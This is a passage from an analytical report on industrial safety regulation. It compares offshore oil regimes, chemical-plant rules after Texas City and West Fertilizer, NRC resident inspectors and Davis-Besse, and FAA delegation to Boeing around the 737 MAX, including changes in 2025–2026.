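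### Comparing the safety records

The National Academies committee and Norway's auditors provide most of the figures in this table, which describe the regimes in the mid-2010s.

| | United States | Britain | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installations | About 2,100 platforms and 60 mobile rigs | About 300 production facilities and 20 mobile units | About 80 platforms and 60 mobile units |
| Regulator's staff | About 850, including 250 inspectors and engineers | About 125 in the offshore division | About 170 |
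| Usual check | A few hours with a checklist, at least once a year | Two or three days by a team of specialists | Teams at onshore control rooms and announced visits |
| Sanctions | Nearly 2,400 notices in 2016 | 35 notices in 2015 | No fines and one suspension, 2013–2017 |

Britain's offshore safety record appears much better than America's. The United States averaged nearly 4 offshore deaths a year from 2009 to 2016, while Britain averaged 0.7 from 2007 to 2015. Britain produced roughly three-quarters as much offshore oil and gas, so the difference in output explains little of the gap.

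However, the American figure includes helicopter crashes and the British one does not. Two crashes off Scotland, in 2009 and 2013, killed 20 people. Adding those deaths raises the British average to about 2.9. The American figure also includes the 11 deaths on Deepwater Horizon, without which it would be about 2.5. It is hard to say from these numbers that either country was safer.

The result also depends heavily on the years chosen. Piper Alpha alone killed as many people as would die in about 42 years at the American average. A comparison that began in 1988 would make Britain look far worse, although the disaster happened under the old British rules and led to the new ones.

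Leaks are even harder to compare. The United States averaged six spills a year of at least 50 barrels, but the National Academies committee had difficulty obtaining comparable figures for the North Sea.

Most Gulf platforms stand in shallow water, and many have no living quarters, so an accident on one of these endangers few people. North Sea platforms can hold hundreds of workers, and harsh weather makes helicopter flights and evacuation more difficult. Some of the Gulf's newer wells, however, reach through very deep water into rock where the pressure is unknown. The Gulf also had 132 operating companies in 2010, many of them small, while the companies in the North Sea are mostly large international firms. Large firms are better able to write a sound risk analysis.

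British and Norwegian officials, companies and unions told the National Academies committee that the change to broad rules had reduced the risk of major accidents, but acknowledged that they could not measure the effect well. Their opinion deserves some weight because the unions had been skeptical at first, but all three groups had helped to build the system.

These records are too weak to show that broad rules are safer than detailed ones, and they do not support leaving safety to companies. Norway employed more than one regulator per installation and Britain one for every two or three. The United States had one inspector or engineer for about every nine, though many of those installations were small. British and Norwegian operators also needed official approval of their safety arrangements before they could start. New Zealand's coal mines had a similar general duty but only two inspectors.

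### The American merger of 2026

In July 2026 the United States reversed part of its 2010 reform. In the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the interior secretary ordered the leasing and safety bureaus to merge into one agency. A separate office still collects royalties, and the safety rules issued since 2010 remain in force.

According to the order, the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster resulted mainly from failures by companies, not from the organization of the old agency. The claim about the disaster may be true, but better enforcement might still have prevented it, as it might have at Upper Big Branch. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (E&E News) reports that reviews after the spill found that safety had lost priority when one agency did everything, and called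 for separate oversight. Former investigators have warned that the merger could weaken oversight again (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

Nobody has measured how much it helps to separate safety regulation from the government's other oil business. Britain and the United States both changed their rules when they made this separation, and the United States also increased its regulator's budget. Keeping royalty collection separate removes one conflict of interest. But the new agency's director will be responsible both for leasing more of the seabed and for stopping unsafe work on it, and the order lists the administration's goal of "energy dominance" among its reasons.

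Cuts to staff and funding may matter more than the merger. The administration proposed reducing the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent, and a House spending bill for 2027 would cut the safety bureau's funding by 11 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. The interior secretary told Congress that the reorganization would centralize support staff in areas such as communications and information technology.

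The government made about 12,000 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, compared with more than 20,000 offshore inspections in 2016. The number of structures also fell, from about 2,100 to 1,300, so there were still roughly nine inspections per structure a year. Under the order, the new director must expand and modernize the inspection program and report on the measures taken within a year.

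## Chemical plants and refineries in the United States and Europe

The United States adopted a management-system rule for chemical plants and oil refineries in 1992, a year before British offshore operators had to start writing safety cases. But American plants could operate without a regulator's approval of their safety arrangements, and for years the government had very few inspectors who could judge those arrangements.

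### Two federal rules for the same plants

In 1984 a toxic gas leak killed several thousand people in Bhopal, India, and in 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23. Congress responded in 1990 by ordering two agencies to write rules to prevent chemical disasters. OSHA's process safety management rule, which took effect in 1992, protects workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996 to protect people and the environment outside the plant.

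Each rule has a list of dangerous chemicals and applies to any process that holds more than a set quantity of one, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable liquid. OSHA's rule requires the firm to:

- analyze what could go wrong in each process
- keep accurate data on its equipment and write operating procedures
- inspect, test and maintain the equipment
- review the safety effects of changing equipment, chemicals or procedures
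- investigate incidents and audit its own compliance.

The EPA divides processes into three groups. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the duties for the strictest group are almost the same as those under OSHA's rule. Simpler processes have fewer duties, and processes whose worst-case release could not reach the public have very few. Every covered plant must also send the EPA a plan that describes its worst-case release and its recent accidents. In its plan for the Texas City refinery, BP wrote that a release of hydrogen fluoride could travel 25 miles, a distance within which 550,000 people lived.

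### The overfilled tower at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a unit that raised the octane of gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, and its weight forced open the relief valves below. The valves discharged into a drum with a tall open stack, and liquid shot out of the stack into the air.

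The vapor ignited, probably when a diesel truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured another 180 people. BP had placed some of the trailers as close as 121 feet from the drum.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules or impose fines, investigated the case for two years. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) blames failures at every level of BP. The refinery had analyzed the unit's hazards, as OSHA's rule required, but the analysts never considered that the tower might overfill. They therefore did not list the level gauge as critical, and it got no priority for maintenance.

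A flare, which burns off escaping vapor, would have made the release much less dangerous. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum and stack at the refinery as unsafe and recommended connecting it to a flare, but withdrew the citation in a settlement. That same year, planners at Amoco, which then owned the refinery, left such work out of a ten-year budget because they thought regulators were unlikely to require it. Their decision is unusually direct evidence that a firm left a known hazard in place because no specific rule forbade it. BP's engineers proposed a flare for the unit in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

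OSHA's rule also required no safety review before a firm cut staff or budgets, although it required one before a firm changed a valve. BP had aimed to cut the refinery's budget by 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005. The refinery's central training staff fell from 28 to eight.

### Why injury rates hid the danger

The recorded injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was about a third of the industry average, although three workers had died there in 2004. BP's senior executives measured and rewarded personal safety but gave less weight to process safety. Because the injury rate was low, they underestimated the risk of an explosion.

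Suppose that neglected maintenance raises a refinery's yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In 99 years out of 100 there will still be no explosion, and the injury count will not change. If the managers also run a successful campaign against falls, the injury rate will go down even though an explosion has become more likely. Failed alarms, overdue repairs and small leaks are closer to the causes of an explosion, and the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that the industry develop and publish indicators of this kind.

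The same statistics misled the regulator, because OSHA's targeting by injury rate directed its planned inspections away from refineries like Texas City.

### How rarely inspectors looked in depth

After 40 trial inspections in 1985 and 1986, OSHA concluded that plants with catastrophic hazards needed a different kind of inspection, one that examined management systems as well as physical conditions. Its instructions for the 1992 rule made a detailed inspection the main method of enforcement. Inspectors were to check whether the firm had a complete program, whether the program was good enough, and whether people followed it. OSHA expected each inspection to take weeks or months.

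Between 1995 and March 2005, federal inspectors made nine planned inspections of this kind in the eight industries that OSHA had singled out, which had about 2,800 plants. State agencies made another 48. At that combined rate, a typical plant would get one about every 500 years. Counting the 106 unplanned inspections, most of which were narrower, shortens the interval to about 175 years.

None of the nine federal inspections was at a refinery, though OSHA made one planned process safety inspection of the Texas City refinery in 1998 under a local program. An official told the CSB that the country's only fully trained and experienced team consisted of three or four inspectors in one Houston office. The EPA had not made a planned audit of the refinery.

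Over the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA collected $77,860 in fines from the refinery. Afterwards it found 301 willful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in OSHA's history. The CSB criticized OSHA for still not comprehensively inspecting the refinery's other 29 units, although the settlement required BP to hire an outside expert to audit the site.

An earlier inspection might have prevented the explosion, though nobody can be sure. An open stack is easy to see, OSHA had already recognized the hazard in 1992, and a specialist who read the hazard analysis could have asked what would happen if the tower overfilled.

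### West Fertilizer and the chemical that was not listed

On April 17, 2013, fire broke out at a small fertilizer depot in West, Texas, and part of its stock of ammonium nitrate exploded. CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) records 15 deaths, 12 of them emergency responders, and more than 260 injuries. The blast also damaged over 150 buildings offsite.

Ammonium nitrate can explode in a fire, but Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* notes that OSHA had left it off the list of chemicals that trigger the process safety rule. The EPA's list omitted it too. An older OSHA explosives standard covered the chemical, but few people in the fertilizer business knew about the standard. According to DTN's *OSHA Shortfalls Seen in West, Texas* (2016), it required sprinklers only for bagged ammonium nitrate in amounts above 2,500 tons, so it did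 not require them for the loose stock at West. The CSB thought sprinklers would probably have made the disaster less severe.

Before the explosion, OSHA had last inspected the depot in February 1985, and its *Inspection Detail* for that visit shows a total penalty of $30. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that after the explosion OSHA found 24 violations and proposed a fine of $118,300. At least some of these violations broke rules that had applied all along, so the gaps in the lists explain only part of the failure. With no visit from OSHA for 28 years, the depot had little reason to find out what those rules required.

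The threat of having to pay for the damage was not an effective substitute for regulation. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures including by regulators led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* puts insured losses at about $230 million. The company's own policy covered $1 million, and it filed for bankruptcy. Its previous insurer had surveyed the site, found safety problems and dropped the company in 2010 for not fixing them. This protected the insurer, but the insurer could not order repairs or close the depot, as a regulator might have done.

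The CSB recommended that OSHA either add fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate to the process safety list or make clear that the explosives standard applies to bulk storage. It also proposed a minimum number of inspections each year in regions with many similar depots, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. Both steps are necessary because adding a chemical to OSHA's list would do little to improve safety at a site that OSHA never inspects.

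### What inspectors found when they visited refineries

OSHA began a national inspection program for refineries in June 2007. Long and Lay (2009) wrote in *Preliminary Findings from Osha's Refinery NEP* that the agency intended to visit every refinery under federal jurisdiction within two years. According to OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009), refining had had more fatal or catastrophic chemical releases in the previous 15 years than any other industry covered by the process safety rule.

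OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* lists the five areas in which inspectors issued most of their process safety citations: equipment and process data, hazard analysis, operating procedures, equipment maintenance, and management of change. BP had problems in all five at Texas City. In slides about the program, OSHA said refineries were not resolving the findings of their own analyses and audits at the rate it expected from large, sophisticated employers. It also found that many still had problems with the location of buildings more than 20 years after the Phillips explosion.

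These results are in one way better evidence than the Texas City investigation, because OSHA set out to inspect refineries whether or not they had exploded, and it found similar faults at many of them. However, the journalist Ashley Johnson reported in *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* that trade associations cited low injury rates, the same statistic that had misled BP, as evidence of better safety.

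By mid-2009 the problems were common enough for OSHA to write to the managers of more than 100 refineries, according to the Department of Labor's *U.S. Labor Departments OSHA issues letters to oil refineries*. The findings show that many refineries had not fully complied with the rule 15 years after it took effect, but they do not show whether the inspections reduced accidents. OSHA merged the program into a broader one for chemical plants in 2017.

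### Europe's Seveso directive

European law on chemical accidents is named after Seveso, an Italian town contaminated by a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The current version, Seveso III, dates from 2012 and sorts sites into two tiers by the amount of dangerous substances they hold. Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Those in the upper tier must also write a safety report, similar to an offshore safety case, and review it at least every five years. The authorities must examine the report, tell the operator their conclusions, and stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

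The directive also requires inspectors to visit each upper-tier site at least once a year and each lower-tier site at least once every three years, unless the country bases its inspection program on a systematic assessment of the risks at each site. If inspectors find an important breach, they must return within six months. National governments set the penalties and decide how many inspectors to employ, so enforcement can be stronger in some countries than in others.

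Britain, then an EU member, had a well-staffed inspection program when the CSB studied it for the Texas City report, with 105 inspectors for high-hazard sites, most of them engineers and scientists. Teams of specialists spent 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections at each of the country's nine refineries, far more time than any U.S. federal inspector had spent at Texas City.

Even this regime did not prevent a very similar accident. In December 2005, nine months after Texas City, a gasoline tank overfilled at the Buncefield oil depot, an upper-tier site north of London. Its gauge had stuck and its high-level switch did not work. The vapor exploded early on a Sunday, injuring 43 people. Nobody died, largely because few people were at work nearby. Frequent inspection makes it more likely that somebody will notice such a fault, but an inspector still has to test the right switch or make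 sure that the operator does.

The European list includes ammonium nitrate, but the threshold for ordinary fertilizer grade is 1,250 tonnes. The explosion at West involved 40 to 60 tons, so the European rule on this chemical probably would not have covered that stock either.

Accident data do not allow a fair comparison between the American and European systems. American plants must report releases from covered processes that caused even one injury on site. EU governments have to report only more serious accidents to the European Commission, for example those that kill someone or put six people on the site in hospital for at least a day. The lists of covered chemicals differ too, and disasters are so rare that one explosion can change which system looks safer for years. The European system clearly requires more checking, but nobody has shown from accident records how much safer this makes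 the plants.

### Contra Costa County's own inspectors

Contra Costa County, east of San Francisco, has several large refineries. After a series of accidents in the 1990s, it adopted an Industrial Safety Ordinance that goes further than the federal rules. For example, it requires firms to consider inherently safer designs and to review how staff cuts and reorganizations affect safety. OSHA's rule did not require such reviews at Texas City. Fees from the regulated firms pay for the inspectors.

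The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that five county engineers inspected 48 sites, about ten per engineer, visiting each site once every three years. Michigan's state agency had two process safety inspectors for 2,800 sites with catastrophic chemical risks, or 1,400 per inspector.

County officials say that major accidents have become fewer and less severe since the ordinance took effect in 1999. This is weak evidence that the ordinance works, because there are so few large sites and refineries elsewhere may have improved too. Chevron's Richmond refinery also had a serious accident under the city's own version of the ordinance, which is almost the same and which county staff enforce.

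On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe at Chevron's Richmond refinery ruptured and released a cloud of hot vapor that caught fire. The cloud engulfed 19 workers, who all escaped, but about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment, mostly for breathing problems. As at Brumadinho, the company had the information it needed. The CSB found that Chevron's own specialists had recommended for years that such pipes be inspected more closely or replaced, and that managers had not acted effectively on their advice.

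The fire also exposed a weakness in the ordinance, which required Chevron to consider safer designs, such as a more corrosion-resistant steel, but gave officials too little power to challenge the company's conclusions. State inspections were limited too. According to the CSB, California's workplace safety agency made three planned visits to the refinery between 2006 and the fire, spending about 150 hours in total and issuing no fines. The local authorities later strengthened their ordinances, and in 2017 California introduced a stricter process safety rule for all its refineries.

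### American rules and the Safety Board in 2025 and 2026

Federal policy on chemical accidents has changed with each recent administration. The EPA expanded its Risk Management Program in January 2017 and reversed most of the new prevention requirements in 2019. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that many of the 2017 provisions never took effect. In 2024 the EPA restored and expanded many of those provisions. It required some plants to study and adopt safer technology and required an outside audit after certain accidents.

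In February 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw or weaken much of the 2024 rule. It estimates that this would save about $235 million to $242 million a year. Most of that, nearly $170 million, is what plants would otherwise have to spend on implementing safer technology. The EPA also proposed either abolishing the requirement for outside audits immediately or keeping a modified version for ten years.

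The agency wants to avoid duplicating OSHA's rule and to remove burdens where no specific data show that the requirements have reduced or would reduce accidents. Avoiding duplication is reasonable, since two agencies enforce nearly identical duties at many plants. The argument about data is weaker, because most of the 2024 requirements had not come into force and so could not have produced results. Once in force, even a useful rule might take decades to show a measurable effect, because accidents are rare.

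SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) says that chemical releases that injured or killed people have risen by nearly 50 percent in recent years. If so, the increase is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the canceled or delayed rules would have prevented it. By August the comment period had closed, and another law firm, Spencer Fane, expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

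The Clean Air Act also contains a general duty to prevent accidental releases of dangerous chemicals. The 2026 proposal does not change this duty, but in September 2026 the EPA issued a separate rule that excludes it from the requirements that a plant's federal operating permit must include. Members of the public can petition the EPA to object to a permit that omits an applicable requirement, as National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review* (2026) explains. They can no longer petition over the general duty, although they still can over the detailed accident-prevention rules.

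In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the CSB in its budget for the 2026 fiscal year, arguing that the board's work duplicated that of the EPA and OSHA. The decision belongs to Congress, which funds the board. But an investigator that does not also enforce the rules is valuable because it can judge the enforcement agencies independently. In its report on Texas City, the CSB criticized OSHA for not inspecting the refinery effectively and noted that the EPA had made no planned audit there before the explosion.

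The board can only recommend changes, but most of the organizations it addressed after Texas City eventually acted. By March 2025, 20 years after the accident, all but one of its 26 recommendations had been closed, according to ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary*. In the one still open, the board asks OSHA to require companies to review the safety effects of mergers, staff changes and budget cuts.

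## Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and delegated certification at Boeing

The engineers who build or run a complicated machine usually know it better than the officials who inspect it. American regulators have dealt with this problem in two ways. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant, an arrangement that some people now propose for AI companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve much of their company's work on the government's behalf.

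### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made its first 20 permanent postings of inspectors to nuclear plants in 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the next year sped up the program, and by 1981 these resident inspectors worked at every operating plant. In 2022 the NRC had about 150 of them, with at least two at each plant.

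Residents read the control room logs, watch operators at work, observe tests and repairs, and ask staff whether they have safety concerns. They also check that the company has fixed the faults it has recorded. Managers cannot easily make conditions look better than usual for an inspector who is always there, the way managers at Upper Big Branch did for visiting mine inspectors. Federal regulations (reproduced by FindLaw) require the plant to give residents office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to regular employees' access.

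An inspector who spends years at one site may start to see things as the company does, which is one route to regulatory capture. The NRC therefore limits each posting to seven years, discourages residents from attending social events with plant employees, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with people who work there. A drawback of rotation is that each new inspector needs time to learn what the previous one knew about the plant.

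Fees from the nuclear industry fund most of the NRC's budget. They covered about $546 million of $626 million in fiscal year 2004, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency. Congress still sets the budget, and the plants cannot choose their inspectors, so the arrangement avoids the conflict of interest that private certifiers had at Brumadinho. But fees can put pressure on the regulator. A 2025 executive order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and enforces the deadline by limiting the fees the agency can recover, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

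### From a finding to closer oversight

Since 2000 the NRC has rated each plant by combining its inspectors' findings with figures that the company reports, such as unplanned changes in power and leaks of cooling water. It marks each result green for very little risk, or white, yellow or red for progressively more. It then uses a table called the Action Matrix to determine how much additional inspection the plant receives.

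This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions, except that the early steps are closer inspection instead of fines. In fiscal year 2003 the NRC proposed fines totaling only $120,000 for power plants. It can also order a plant to shut down, but by 2004 it had done this to an operating plant only once, in 1987, after it discovered control room staff asleep on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

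Ratings of this kind depend on what inspectors find. Suppose one plant has five violations and an inspector who finds 80 percent of them, while another has ten and an inspector who finds 30 percent. The inspectors will record four violations at the first plant and three at the second, so the regulator will pay more attention to the first plant even though it is safer.

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, addressed this problem using data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. His statistical models estimated how often violations occurred separately from how often inspectors detected them, and allowed for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. He used them to rank plants by their tendency to break the rules, to compare detection rates among inspectors, and to examine whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events. Estimates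 of unrecorded violations depend heavily on the models' assumptions. As with American coal mines, the data include no uninspected plants for comparison.

### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The lid was six inches of carbon steel over a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. Only the lining still held back the pressurized cooling water, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

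The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The water had leaked through cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten away the steel for at least four years. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, and they saw several signs of the leak.

Before mid-1998, the plant lost no more than about 0.06 gallons of cooling water a minute from unidentified leaks. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons, mostly because of a faulty valve. After the company repaired the valve in 1999, the rate stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, several times the old level. The NRC did not pursue the increase because its limit was 1 gallon a minute.

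Boric acid also coated the building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before 1998. Workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, until the job became routine maintenance. The radiation monitors, whose filters normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, and the filters collected rust particles. A company official said that in 2000 he showed one resident a report with photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The resident did not remember the report, but told GAO he would not have considered the condition significant at the time.

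GAO concluded that the resident inspectors had the evidence but did not know what it meant. Some specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have understood it, but the agency had no systematic way to pass on observations that seemed minor. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refueling had not heard of the NRC's warnings about boric acid.

The NRC considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it concentrated on other plants in the region. The regional post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for a total of well over a year between 1997 and 2000. When the NRC introduced its color ratings in 2000, it also told inspectors to report only issues of more than minor significance. The leak was below the legal limit, so inspectors stopped including it in their reports, and every rating was green until workers found the hole.

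### The shutdown order that the NRC drafted

The NRC had a chance to find the corrosion earlier. In spring 2001 a plant in South Carolina discovered dangerous cracks in its reactor tubes, and in August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled at the end of March 2002.

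NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by December, but the agency compromised on a mid-February shutdown. It had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so it used guidance for changing a license, and it did not explain its decision for more than a year. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

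The NRC later made a preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted 2 to 13 months after February 16. The delay to February therefore probably did not leave the lid about to fail, but the March 31 date that FirstEnergy wanted was only about two weeks before the earliest estimated failure.

The NRC argued in its defense that it has to rely on companies for complete and accurate information. This is a reasonable excuse for missing facts that a company hides, but resident inspectors had seen much of the evidence at Davis-Besse. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the agency's own task force called the damage preventable and said the NRC had failed to use information it already had. The agency still rejected GAO's proposals for specific guidance on shutdowns and for a way to detect early signs of declining safety. It argued that the second proposal would draw it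 into managing the plants.

The NRC fined the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, more than $5 million, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections*. The two-year closure and repairs cost the company about $640 million, over 100 times as much. For more than a decade it had put off, mainly because of the cost, a modification that would have let workers see the lid properly. Its managers had strong financial reasons to look for corrosion but did not realize how much the company stood to lose.

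### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

In 2026 the NRC made its largest change to reactor inspections since 2000. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed cutting direct inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent, from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. The reduction includes cuts the agency had already approved, as well as cuts to security inspections. The commissioners approved the proposal on March 25.

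The NRC's staff noted that the number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years. Emergency reactor shutdowns had fallen by about half, despite a slight recent rise, and findings worse than green had fallen by about 70 percent. The shutdown figures are fairly convincing evidence that plants became safer, because they do not depend on an inspector's judgment. But the plants improved while inspectors were spending around 2,000 hours a year at each site, so the trend cannot show that 1,250 hours would be enough.

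Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, but specialists will visit less often. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) reduces the frequency of a major engineering inspection from every year to every three years and gives residents some of the specialists' work after extra training. Davis-Besse suggests this exchange is risky, because the residents there saw the signs of corrosion but needed a specialist to interpret them.

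The commission also changed the test that determines which minor findings inspectors must document. Companies still have to correct every violation, but a similar test kept the leak at Davis-Besse out of the reports. At least one NRC employee formally objected to the new test. Under a separate decision in January, certain white findings no longer count toward closer oversight if the company finds the fault itself, which rewards companies for looking for faults. The NRC still follows up on these findings. By 2028 the plants will also run the security drills that the NRC now leads, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

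In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, Nilsen (2026) quoted an NRC official who said that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning "don't yield a lot of safety benefit" because companies now manage these areas well. An NRC employee told her that the cuts to inspection hours probably would not cause another major accident but could lead inspectors to miss things. The NRC can restore the hours if safety declines significantly. It plans to assess the combined effect of its reforms by the end of 2028, but two years of good results will provide little evidence about the risk of a serious accident.

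The agency is also losing experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions, and that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most senior staff. In September a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effect of the changes.

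### Why the FAA lets Boeing employees approve designs

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify that the design meets its safety standards. This takes thousands of tests and calculations, and for decades the FAA has let engineers at the manufacturers approve many of them. The FAA used to choose these engineers individually, and they reported to FAA specialists. Under a 2005 rule, a manufacturer can instead set up its own unit of authorized employees. The company chooses and manages them, while the FAA oversees the unit.

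The FAA delegates because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft and because replacing them would require many more FAA staff. The agency's acting administrator told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The safety record also seemed to support the system, as no US passenger airline had suffered a major fatal crash since 2009.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members at the time, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. The members represented the FAA, but Boeing paid and promoted them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

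### The flight control software on the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat farther forward than on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The company wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

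MCAS was originally meant for rare high-speed maneuvers and could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could act on a reading from a single sensor and act again seconds after a pilot corrected it.

The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA test pilots knew about the change but that key certification engineers did not. The officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know either, and they agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Over the same period, the FAA handed more of the review to Boeing, whose unit was responsible for about a third of the MAX's 87 certification plans at first and about nine in ten by November 2016.

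Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee that investigated the 737 MAX found that some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this session and did not report it to the agency.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and the plane crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to disable the tail motor and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days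 later, after most other countries had done so.

Delegation explains only part of this. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that FAA specialists would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had known the full details. As at Davis-Besse, some officials had part of the information, but the people best able to interpret it did not have it. Boeing also had more to gain from staying silent than an independent examiner would have. The FAA itself decided to let the MAX fly after the first crash and, like the NRC at Davis-Besse, did so despite a worrying estimate of the risk.

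### The reform of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but limited it:

- The FAA must approve the individual members of a large manufacturer's unit and give them advisers within the agency.
- It must review critical design features itself before it can delegate work on them, including the assumptions about how pilots will react.
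- Manufacturers must tell it about safety-critical systems and later changes to them.
- It can fine managers' interference with unit members.

Congress also required a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganized its certification unit to better protect members from retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example when setting their pay.

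### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel months earlier to reach damaged rivets, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts were back in place.

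The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also criticized the FAA for failing to deal with repeated faults in Boeing's records of removed parts. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, instead of leaving this to Boeing. This change did not help, because the bolts were out of sight by the time the FAA issued the certificate.

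FAA administrator Mike Whitaker told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on paperwork audits. The FAA set out to increase the number of inspectors at Boeing and its main supplier from 24 to 55, and had them spend more time on the factory floor. It also barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month. A strike and Boeing's own quality problems kept output below that limit until 2025, so the cap had little effect at first.

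In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. In one, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the unit to approve a MAX that the member considered noncompliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The 2020 act had made such pressure punishable, but the proposed fine for all the violations was a small fraction of the price of one airliner.

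That month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final certificates, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. In October the FAA raised the cap to 42 aircraft a month. These terms were still in place at the start of 2026, and the authorization for Boeing's unit runs until 2028.

### Independence, expertise, cost and the power to stop work

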